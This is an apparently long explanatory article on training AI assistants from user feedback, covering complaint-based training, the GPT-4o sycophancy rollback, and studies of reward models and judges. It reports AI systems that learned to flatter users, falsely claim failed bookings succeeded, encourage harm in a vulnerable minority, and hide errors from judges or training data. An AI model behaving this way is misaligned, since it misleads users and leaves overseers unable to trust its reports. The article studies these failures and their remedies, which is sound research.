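Showing the complaint improved results on short questions but made them considerably worse on long requests. The pattern was similar but weaker with requests from LMSYS. There, the complaint helped Vicuna on short questions and made no difference to Mistral, but it lowered both models' scores on long requests. In all four comparisons on long requests, random requests were at least as good as those users had complained about, so complaints didn't help find the most useful requests to train on.

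Liu and colleagues suggest that the trained models learned to guess at unspoken wishes, because their training pairs match a request with a reply to something the user had not yet said. A model that learns to give vegan recipes when asked for pasta recipes may do well when a request is vague, but WildBench requests spell out what they want, and guessing then makes replies worse. A reward model's comparisons of new replies to LMSYS requests fit this explanation. Given only the original request, it preferred the reply written with the complaint just 19 per cent of the time. Given the complaint as well, it preferred that reply 48 per cent of the time, still no better than even.

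Self-distillation has the same problem, because the updated policy has to answer without seeing the complaint. But it mainly changes the words whose probability the complaint affects, while imitation trains the model on every word of the new reply. That may be why Kleine Buening and colleagues saw milder declines. They didn't test their models on WildBench, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

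### Which words help?

Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL, which comes from a different team, trains on the verdict and the words together. As described earlier, a judge model scores each reply +1, −1 or 0 from the user's next message. It also decides whether the message contains a usable correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint. For "you should have checked the file first", the hint would tell the agent to check the file before acting. The agent's model then scores its reply again with the hint in view, much as in the example about water. The loss for each token is the sum of two parts:

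$$L_i = L_i^{\text{verdict}} + L_i^{\text{hint}}$$

The second part does not apply when the user's message contains no correction. Poor hints make training unstable because they can pull the probabilities far from anything the agent would normally write. Wang and colleagues therefore have the judge write several hints and keep the one that best preserves the agent's most likely words. They also limit how much a hint can change the score of any single token.

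Three simulated users, all played by a language model, tested the system. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these wishes in their first message. The test measured how many sessions it took before the agent's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row.

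| Method | Sessions, one model for all three users | Sessions, a separate model for each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verdicts and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Written memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Adding hints to verdicts saved about four to six sessions, but hints alone took longer than verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues point out that verdicts are available more often. In a test with a larger model, verdicts plus well-chosen hints took about 12.5 sessions, while verdicts plus randomly chosen hints took 16.1, slightly more than verdicts alone.

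When each user had their own model, training had no real advantage over Mem0, which stores what it learns about a user as text and adds that text to later conversations. Wang and colleagues object that stored text makes every conversation longer to process, but these users' wishes were simple, such as no bold type or at least 100 tokens of grading, and can fit in a short note. When all three users shared one model, training did better than Mem0, perhaps because their wishes were related.

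Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, studied which form of written feedback teaches the most. They trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on 282 difficult mathematics problems in three ways. The first used only a verdict of right or wrong on each answer. The second used self-distillation with a complete correct solution in view. In the third, a much larger model compared the small model's work with the correct solution and wrote a critique that followed the small model's steps, copying those that were right, replacing the first wrong one and continuing from there.

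| Feedback | Attempts that were correct | Problems where the most common answer was correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right or wrong | 19.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Complete solution | 30.6% | 13 of 30 |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 17 of 30 |

The complete solution contained everything the model needed to know, but it worked less well than the critique. A mathematician who solves a problem another way also words the correct steps differently. Given such a solution, the model assigned a lower probability to almost all of its own wording, so even a fully correct attempt got negative rewards. The critique kept the wording of the correct steps, so the negative rewards clustered around the error.

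Small changes to the critique could undo this. When the critic wrote "this step is correct" without copying the step, the correct steps got negative rewards again. When it copied the wrong step and then corrected it, the wrong step got a positive reward. Kara and Ersoy suspect that language models tend to repeat text they have just seen, even when a correction follows. If the same happens with users' complaints, "you wrote January, but it was April" could make "January" more likely. The user's raw follow-up would then teach the model less well than a hint that mentions only April.

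The experiment was small, with 30 test problems, and the researchers used those same problems to pick the best point in training separately for each measure. They also chose problems that the model solved in fewer than five of 16 attempts, where most verdicts are simply "wrong". Unlike a user, the critic was a stronger model that had the correct solution. An annoyed user also rarely copies out the good parts of a reply before correcting the bad one. The study therefore shows what a careful, informed critic can add to a verdict. A developer could use a second model to turn users' short complaints into similar critiques, but that model would need to know the right answer or get it from the complaint.

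### Looking for the cause

Sometimes the material an agent works from needs to change, rather than the model. Companies give their agents written procedures, databases and tool descriptions, and an agent that follows an outdated procedure will give bad advice however well it reasons. *TRACE*, by researchers at Amazon, describes a system that responds to a complaint by searching for the faulty document or instruction.

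In their main example, a finance clerk asks an assistant to check a $45,000 consulting bill before paying it. The company's written procedure allows ordinary approval for bills under $50,000, but the company had lowered the limit to $25,000 in October and nobody updated the procedure. The assistant looks up the procedure, checks the supplier, order, contract and budget, and approves the payment. Every tool works, but an audit then catches the mistake, and the clerk returns to complain that consulting bills over $25,000 now need approval from the purchasing department.

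The system first works out how the assistant's advice differed from what the clerk expected. A language model then reads the record of the assistant's work backwards from the answer to find the earliest step that introduced the difference. Three later steps also look suspicious. The assistant ignored two database results showing that the purchasing department should be involved, and it searched for the supplier's contract instead of the purchasing rules. But all three mistakes followed from the outdated procedure.

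A second component treats this diagnosis as a guess and checks it. It opens the procedure, searches the company's documents, finds the October policy and proposes the new limit, which a person has to approve. Retraining the model on the same complaint could have done harm, because it would have penalised the assistant for following a written procedure, which it should normally do.

The researchers tested the system on 60 invented conversations in which they had planted a fault. It identified the faulty step in 72.7 per cent of them. In 82 per cent, it proposed the right kind of change to the right file, sometimes after correcting a wrong diagnosis. The second figure doesn't measure whether the change was well worded or whether the assistant gave better advice afterwards. In a separate test on ten long conversations of 14 or 15 steps each, the system found the faulty step in only four.

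Checking the files helped most when the fault lay in the company's reference documents. The system had to decide whether to correct an existing entry or add a missing one, and it chose correctly 83 per cent of the time when it could read the files and 33 per cent when it couldn't.

Real complaints would be harder to work with. The system recognised every dissatisfied user in the test, but so did a model that was simply asked "Is the user dissatisfied?". On real ChatGPT conversations, the best detectors were right only about one time in three. The clerk's complaint also included the new limit, so the system knew what to search for. "No, that's not it" would have given it much less information. The clerk complained only because an audit had found the mistake. Until then, the record showed a polite request, five successful tool calls and a satisfied user.

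## Why does training for satisfaction produce flattery and concealment?

An assistant can prevent a complaint by giving better advice, flattering the user or hiding a fault. The developer gets the same thumbs-up or silence in all three cases, and can't tell from either why the user was content.

Flattery and concealment are also often easier to learn than giving better help. Suppose an assistant finds the real reason for a changed pension payment 20 per cent of the time. Suppose also that users approve of 90 per cent of correct explanations, 30 per cent of admissions that it couldn't find the reason, and 70 per cent of confident wrong guesses, because most users can't check them. An assistant that admits its failures then wins approval 42 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), and one that bluffs wins it 74 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7). Even if the honest assistant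 found the reason half the time, it would reach only 60 per cent. That improvement might require new tools or more knowledge, but a pretrained model can already write a confident guess.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it reached all users by the next day. Many quickly complained of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is much more detailed, and describes a model that also validated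 users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards, including ones for whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Among other changes, it also altered how the model used its memory of a user and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

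A weighted average of two rewards shows how this can happen:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the primary reward is one point higher for an honest reply than for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward is three points higher for the flattering reply. If the developer raises $w$ from 0.10 to 0.22, the honest reply still leads by 0.12 points. Now suppose that better memory helps the model tailor its flattery, widening the gap in the thumbs reward from three points to four. At a weight of 0.10, the honest reply still leads by 0.50. But with both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.10, even though each change looked harmless when the developer tested it alone. OpenAI has not published its formula or weights, but it says that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

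The finished update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Those users were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Some of OpenAI's expert testers, though, said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy before the release.

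OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releasing models, although its guidelines discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against testers' impressions, and it relied on the numbers. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

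Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, run a trial phase for volunteers and announce even subtle updates. In its earlier account, it had promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities.

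OpenAI did not establish that the thumbs reward caused the flattery. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". It has not published an experiment that repeats the training with only the thumbs reward removed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion internally, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But they also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself sycophantic, and that the company kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reward introduced in April can't explain flattery that was already present in March, so the ratings probably strengthened an existing tendency. Earlier ratings may also have contributed to that tendency, since OpenAI's first account mentions thumbs ratings as a regular part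 of its training.

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback", without saying how. It also said it was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness and still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits had counted in favour of the April update, so tracking them would not have exposed its problems.

The commercial pressure also remained. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

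Other companies' models flatter people too. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38 per cent of its chatbot Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions, so an average across all conversations would have hidden their higher rates. The figures don't show whether training on approval caused the behaviour.

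### False bookings and a vulnerable minority

An experiment can isolate the effect of ratings in a way that the GPT-4o incident could not. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot whose developer had already trained it to be safe. In every round, the chatbot talked to users played by a language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, updated the chatbot with KTO, the method for learning from single verdicts, and began again. They used four settings in which they expected trouble:

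| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hide the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Reveals a strong opinion in a question | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

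The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds, even though it had behaved almost faultlessly in most settings at the start. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

In the booking setting, users couldn't see the chatbot's commands to the booking tool, and they tended to give bad ratings when it admitted an error. It learned to avoid admitting errors by claiming that the booking had succeeded, trying to talk the user out of the trip (for instance by mentioning the weather in New York), or carrying on as if nothing had happened and asking for more details.

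At first, every user in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share to 2 per cent. The background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that everyone else was independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell the groups apart by the background text, but any clue that correlates with users' reactions can lead to different treatment. The result held even when the text didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

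Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores didn't change at all. Having the chatbot reason in writing before it replied didn't help much either, because it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply.

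One of the two remedies tested was to mix examples from standard safety datasets into every round. In the therapy setting, this reduced the harm only a little, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought it had worked.

The other remedy was to have a different language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but none of the versions tested was reliable. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then did more to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder for a filter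 to recognise as harmful and for a traveller to notice.

Real users might behave differently from the simulated ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, also rated most of the conversations, and the researchers' instructions determined which users would reward harmful advice. The experiments therefore show how training on such ratings changes a model, but not how many people would give them. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting is unrealistic, but reply that a small minority of such users is enough. They also argue that the false bookings don't depend on any special weakness in the users, because nobody can see a hidden command. They add that repeated training on real people would be very costly and might be unethical in these settings. They also cite an experiment with human evaluators, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on approval led language models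 to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions.

The reply's claim about a vulnerable minority is convincing. A service that collects ten million ratings a day would get 200,000 of them from 2 per cent of its users, if they rated as often as everyone else. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite estimates that 5 to 15 per cent of the population is prone to delusional thinking. Neither figure measures how many users would reward harmful advice, but together they make it plausible that such a minority exists.

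The booking result needs more caution because those conversations lasted only two turns, so no simulated traveller reached the airport and found that there was no ticket. A real company would hear from some travellers who did, but their complaints would discourage the lie only if the company traced them back to the original conversation, which may be weeks old by then. Training has still favoured hidden failures in a real product, Cursor, whose agent learned to make broken tool calls that kept its failures out of the training data.

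### When the judge sees only part of the work

The traveller who can't see the booking tool is an example of partial observability, the condition of a judge who sees only part of what a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved what training on approval does under this condition. In their model, people compare attempts at a task from what they can observe. When an observation fits several possible events, the judge has a belief about how likely each one is and goes by the average value of the possibilities. Training then maximises how good the work looks, $J_{\text{obs}}$, rather than how good it is, $J$. The two are related by

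$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

where $\bar{E}^{+}$ is the average amount by which the judge overrates the policy's results and $\bar{E}^{-}$ the average amount by which the judge underrates them.

Suppose the policy that looks best to the judge is not the best policy. It then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the equation implies that the judge overrates it more, underrates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better because the judge overrates it more, and overjustification when a policy does worse work but the judge underrates it less. They prove that training on approval must produce at least one of these whenever it fails to find the best policy, provided that what happened fully determines what the judge sees.

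Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explained the difference to Filan in the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. His example is a child who has to clean the house but wants to play. The child can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or the child can keep carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it, although they are trying to watch television and the detour slows the cleaning. Emmons stresses that the definitions don't require any intention to deceive. An assistant can arrive at either behaviour by trial and error, without any idea of what the judge believes.

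In Lang and colleagues' simplest example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The judge sees only a log, and the assistant can add a short command that keeps error messages out of it. The driver is worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 points if it installs and subtracts 5 if it fails. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the judge would rather know about it.

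Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 11 points in total, an open failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the assistant had never tried to install CUDA. A judge who thinks both explanations equally likely values the log at −2, the average of 1 for not trying and −5 for a hidden failure. The hidden failure therefore looks better than an open one, although it is worse. Hiding errors appears to average 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 points per attempt, but the true average is 3.

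| | Real value, 50% chance of success | As a half-suspicious judge sees it | Real value, 10% chance of success | As a very suspicious judge sees it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Install the driver and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Training on the half-suspicious judge's approval teaches the assistant to hide errors. When the chance of success is 50 per cent, hiding errors stops increasing the assistant's expected approval only if the judge is more than five-sixths sure that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure.

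More suspicion doesn't always solve the problem, though. In the two right-hand columns, the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the driver. But stopping produces a silent log, which the judge is 90 per cent sure conceals a failure. The assistant therefore gets the most approval by attempting an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues prove that when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no degree of suspicion leads this training to the right behaviour.

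The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, and it assumes an ideal judge who makes consistent comparisons and never runs out of patience. It also leaves out the difficulty that a chatbot reporting on its own work, like the booking chatbot, writes much of the evidence that the user relies on. In Lang and colleagues' model, the system can't simply tell the judge what happened.

### Modelling what the judge believes

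If judges' beliefs cause the problem, a developer could try to account for them in training. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which they gave the learning algorithm the judge's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Ordinary training found it in none. The algorithm failed in the case with the half-suspicious judge, where the assistant kept hiding errors. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The judge's feedback therefore determines only an average value for success with and without hidden errors, and a reward that greatly overvalues success with hidden errors fits that feedback as well as the correct one.

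Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, developed the idea into a more general proposal. They start from a well-known mishap in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stayed in front of the ball, and people watching a video thought that it had taken hold and approved. A developer who knew what they thought they saw could credit the approval to grasping instead of to the hand's real position. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a long task, so Lang and Forré describe the work by a list of features that matter to the judge:

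$$\text{feedback} = \sum_k \varepsilon_k R_k \qquad\qquad \text{true value} = \sum_k \lambda_k R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is how much the judge likes feature $k$, $\varepsilon_k$ is how strongly the judge believes it is present, and $\lambda_k$ is how strongly it really is present. The developer works out the $R_k$ from the feedback and the judge's beliefs, then uses them to score what actually happened.

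Suppose a programmer gives 2 points to code that works and takes off 5 for a security hole. The programmer misses the hole in one piece of working code and gives it 2, so ordinary training would teach the system that code like this is good. In another piece of working code, the programmer spots the hole and gives −3. A developer who knows what the programmer noticed each time can work out that the penalty for a hole is 5 points and correct the first score from 2 to −3. The programmer can therefore miss a fault in some cases and still teach the system to avoid it.

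This works only under demanding conditions. The developer has to know what the judge believed, or have a model of those beliefs flexible enough to include the true ones. The judge's beliefs also have to vary enough to separate the features, so in practice the judge must notice each kind of fault at least some of the time. If the programmer never spotted a security hole, the feedback would contain no information about security holes, and a reward that favoured them would fit it perfectly. Value also has to be a simple sum of the features, much the same assumption that made credit assignment manageable.

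Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a very capable language model as the list of features. To imitate a less capable judge, they would ask the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they didn't test it.

Modelling people's beliefs also addresses concealment better than flattery, because someone who enjoys hearing that a soggy cereal cafe has potential has read the whole reply. If they mistake the flattery for an honest opinion, a model of their beliefs could help, but they may also know that it is flattery and like it anyway.

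In real life, judges would sometimes notice a false booking, as the condition requires, because some travellers would turn up at the airport without a ticket. However, a pensioner who gets a plausible but wrong explanation for a changed payment may never find out.

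## Which faults do users not complain about?

A pensioner who gets a plausible but wrong explanation may well press thumbs-up, and so may most other people who get the same one. Asking more of them doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake for the same reason. This is systematic error, or bias. Random error has causes that differ from one rating to the next, such as a slip of the finger or a bad mood, so it largely cancels out when developers average many ratings. The typical error of an average combines the two:

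$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here $b$ is the bias that the ratings share, $\sigma$ measures how much individual ratings vary, and $n$ is the number of independent ratings. Quadrupling $n$ halves the random part, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, but the bias stays the same however many ratings are collected.

Suppose assistant A correctly explains a changed payment to 81 of every 100 pensioners, and assistant B to 80. Everyone who gets a correct explanation approves, but B words its wrong explanations so confidently that another 1.5 in every 100 of its users approve. B therefore has a higher approval rate than A, 81.5 per cent against 81, even though it is correct less often.

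| Ratings, half for each assistant | Chance that B comes out ahead |
|---:|---:|
| 200 | about 54% |
| 20,000 | about 82% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% |

With a million ratings, A, the better assistant, has less than one chance in ten billion of outscoring B. With only 200, a developer would have a nearly even chance of picking A. Single ratings vary by about 39 percentage points here, so after about 700 ratings the bias in B's score is larger than the random error. Further ratings reduce the random error but not the bias, so they make the score hardly more accurate.

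A bias that raised both systems' approval rates equally would cancel out in the comparison. Faults that make the worse system more popular, or at least no less popular, are a bigger problem for developers. Finding these faults requires other information, and which information depends on why users don't complain.

### Faults that people enjoy

People sometimes like a reply because of its faults. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for signs that Claude might leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. In some conversations, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that this was "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote messages that users then sent word for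 word.

Another version of Claude graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, though this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs, one in 2,100 a severe risk to the user's moral judgment, and one in 6,000 a severe risk to the user's decisions. Mild cases of each risk occurred in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations.

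Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk. This was true for each of the three risks and consistent across subjects.

The ratings were higher than average, so users probably either didn't notice the risk or didn't mind it. This doesn't prove that they liked the risky part, because nobody saw a more careful version of the same conversation, and people who choose to rate may differ from those who don't.

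Ratings were also above average when users' messages showed that they had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its moral judgments, and regretted it. Anthropic interprets this as ratings reversing once people act. However, the instructions for identifying the low-rated cases required users to express regret, which made low ratings almost certain. The instructions did not require regret for false beliefs, and most users who had adopted one still held it when the conversation ended.

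Over the same period, the monthly share of thumbs-up ratings rose from about 76 to 84 per cent, and the share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose too. A developer who tracked only these ratings would have seen steady improvement. Sharma and colleagues can't say why both shares rose. Better models may have left users with fewer plain failures to complain about, or different people may have started giving ratings.

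Experiments can directly compare an agreeable reply with a critical one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 804 people imagine themselves in a quarrel described on an internet forum, where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the forum. Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds of chat, with a model instructed either to take their side or not to take it. The version published in the journal *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment with 801 people, some of whom believed that a human had written the reply. The figures below show how people who got the supportive reply differed from those who got the critical one.

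| | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, human or AI adviser | Real conflict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +15% | +9% |

People also trusted the supportive model more, and in the first two experiments they were 13 per cent more willing to return to it. Some called it "objective" or "fair". Believing that a machine wrote the reply lowered their opinion of it but did not make it less persuasive.

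The imagined quarrels give clearer evidence of harm, because independent readers had already decided who was at fault. In the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side and had asked for ambiguous situations, so some participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves. The experiments also had no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took a neutral answer as support, so the figures compare support with criticism, not flattery with ordinary advice.

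Someone who isn't being flattered can often recognise flattery. Eleven AI models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average when responding to 2,000 posts whose writers had been condemned by forum members. A developer can also check for flattery without judges by describing the same quarrel to an assistant twice, once from each side. If the assistant tells both people they did nothing wrong, it has probably flattered at least one of them.

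In a test with 360 invented conversations, Sharma and colleagues chose the replies that scored highest on a reward model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This didn't much change how common risky replies were.

### Harm that comes later

Independent judges can't rate consequences that haven't happened yet. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RLHS*, using a shopping chatbot. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the specifications, so the customer has to ask. A rating at the end of the chat depends on what the customer expects from the purchase, which the chatbot has just influenced.

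Their remedy is to show the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In simplified notation, the two ratings measure different averages:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

$U(s)$ is how much the customer benefits if the facts are $s$, for example if the television really has 8K resolution. $V_{\text{now}}$ averages $U(s)$ over what the customer believes after the chat, $b$. $V_{\text{later}}$ averages it over the predictions of a simulator, $P$, that isn't given the chat. The chatbot can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by making a television sound better than it is. That doesn't change the simulator's predictions, so the chatbot can raise $V_{\text{later}}$ only by helping the customer make a better decision.

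Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of the chat and another on ratings given after customers had learned whether the product met their requirement. A larger language model played the customers. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while one trained on later ratings told the customer that none of the televisions had it.

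They then had 200 people shop with the two chatbots. Each person rated the service, learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
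| Real value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

On the scale for real value, −1 means buying a product without the required feature, 0 means buying nothing and 1 means buying the cheapest suitable product. On average, customers of the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing.

At the end of the chat, users rated the two chatbots almost equally, with a difference of 0.05 points. If that difference is real, a developer could detect it with about 6,400 ratings for each chatbot, by the rule of thumb for A/B tests. A developer who acted on those ratings would choose the chatbot with nearly three times as much regret.

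The experiment was an easy case for later ratings. Participants shopped for things the researchers had told them to want and learned the truth within minutes. The simulator also had the correct specifications. A simulator for pension advice would need the correct pension rules, and if it made the same mistake as the assistant, the later rating would be wrong too. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to exploit the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. That removes the reward for raising false hopes, but a simulator that always misses the same harm still produces biased ratings.

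Outcomes are better evidence where developers can get them. A shop can count returned goods, and Cursor already checks how much of its agent's code users keep. An assistant could ask the pensioner a month later whether the explanation turned out to be right. But bad advice about savings may take twenty years to cause harm, and by then the developer will have replaced the model many times.

### People the average leaves out

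Average approval can rise while a product becomes unusable for some of the people who rate it. Suppose an assistant starts to present its pension answers as charts. Approval rises from 80 to 82 per cent among 95 of every 100 users. The other five use software that reads text aloud but can't read charts, and their approval falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Overall approval still rises, from 80 to 80.4 per cent.

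In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) examined this problem in 1,300 emotional support conversations. The people seeking help had rated the supporter from one to five stars after every two messages. Fu and colleagues classed those who gave four or five stars more than 60 per cent of the time as the majority, and the rest, in 18.6 per cent of the conversations, as the minority. They also sorted the supporters' messages into emotional ones, such as reassurance, and practical ones, such as questions and suggestions.

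| Share of messages rated four or five stars | Majority | Minority | Everyone, roughly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emotional support | 94% | 44% | 85% |
| Practical support | 91% | 33% | 80% |

The last column, which weights the groups by their share of conversations, looks good even though the minority disliked more than half of the messages of either kind. However, "minority" here only means people who gave few high ratings, so their low scores follow from the definition. They may have had different needs, worse supporters or stricter standards.

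Emotional support was rated 11 points above practical support in the minority and 3 points above it in the majority, which Fu and colleagues take as a sign that the groups want different things. But the majority's ratings had little room to rise. In both groups, the odds of a high rating were about 1.6 times as high for emotional support as for practical support. Both groups preferred the same kind of support, so these figures alone don't show that the average hid a conflict between them.

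Their method for finding groups could still be useful, since developers rarely know in advance which users a product is failing. It starts with two copies of a language model and assigns each user to the copy that better predicts the text of that user's conversations. Each copy then trains on the conversations of its assigned users, which makes the copies more different, and the process repeats for ten rounds. Fu and colleagues used the resulting groups to improve predictions of satisfaction, and report that the gains were especially clear for under-represented users.

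A developer could then compare approval within each group and find a drop like the one among people who can't read charts. This works only if the affected people talk differently enough for the method to separate them, and if they stay long enough to give ratings, which someone who can't use the product at all may not do.

Breaking users down into groups can't reveal harm to people who aren't users. When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, the other person in it can't rate the reply. Cheng and colleagues found that users were more satisfied with supportive replies, although these were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote that person a letter. Among those who had read a supportive reply, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had read a critical one.

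In Sharma and colleagues' study, potentially false beliefs were most often about an absent person's thoughts and feelings. For example, Claude might assure a user that their ex-partner was a narcissist after hearing only the user's side of the story. To discover this harm, a developer has to ask the other person or appoint a judge to represent their interests. A company can also let non-users report harm from its assistant, although the ex-partner may never know that an AI was involved.

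### Two systems with the same record

Users do not complain about faults that have not yet affected anyone. Suppose a pension depends on how many years a person has worked. One assistant has learned the rule for calculating it, while another has memorised the right amount for every number of years that users have asked about so far. Their answers have been identical, but the second assistant will be wrong when someone first asks about 47 years.

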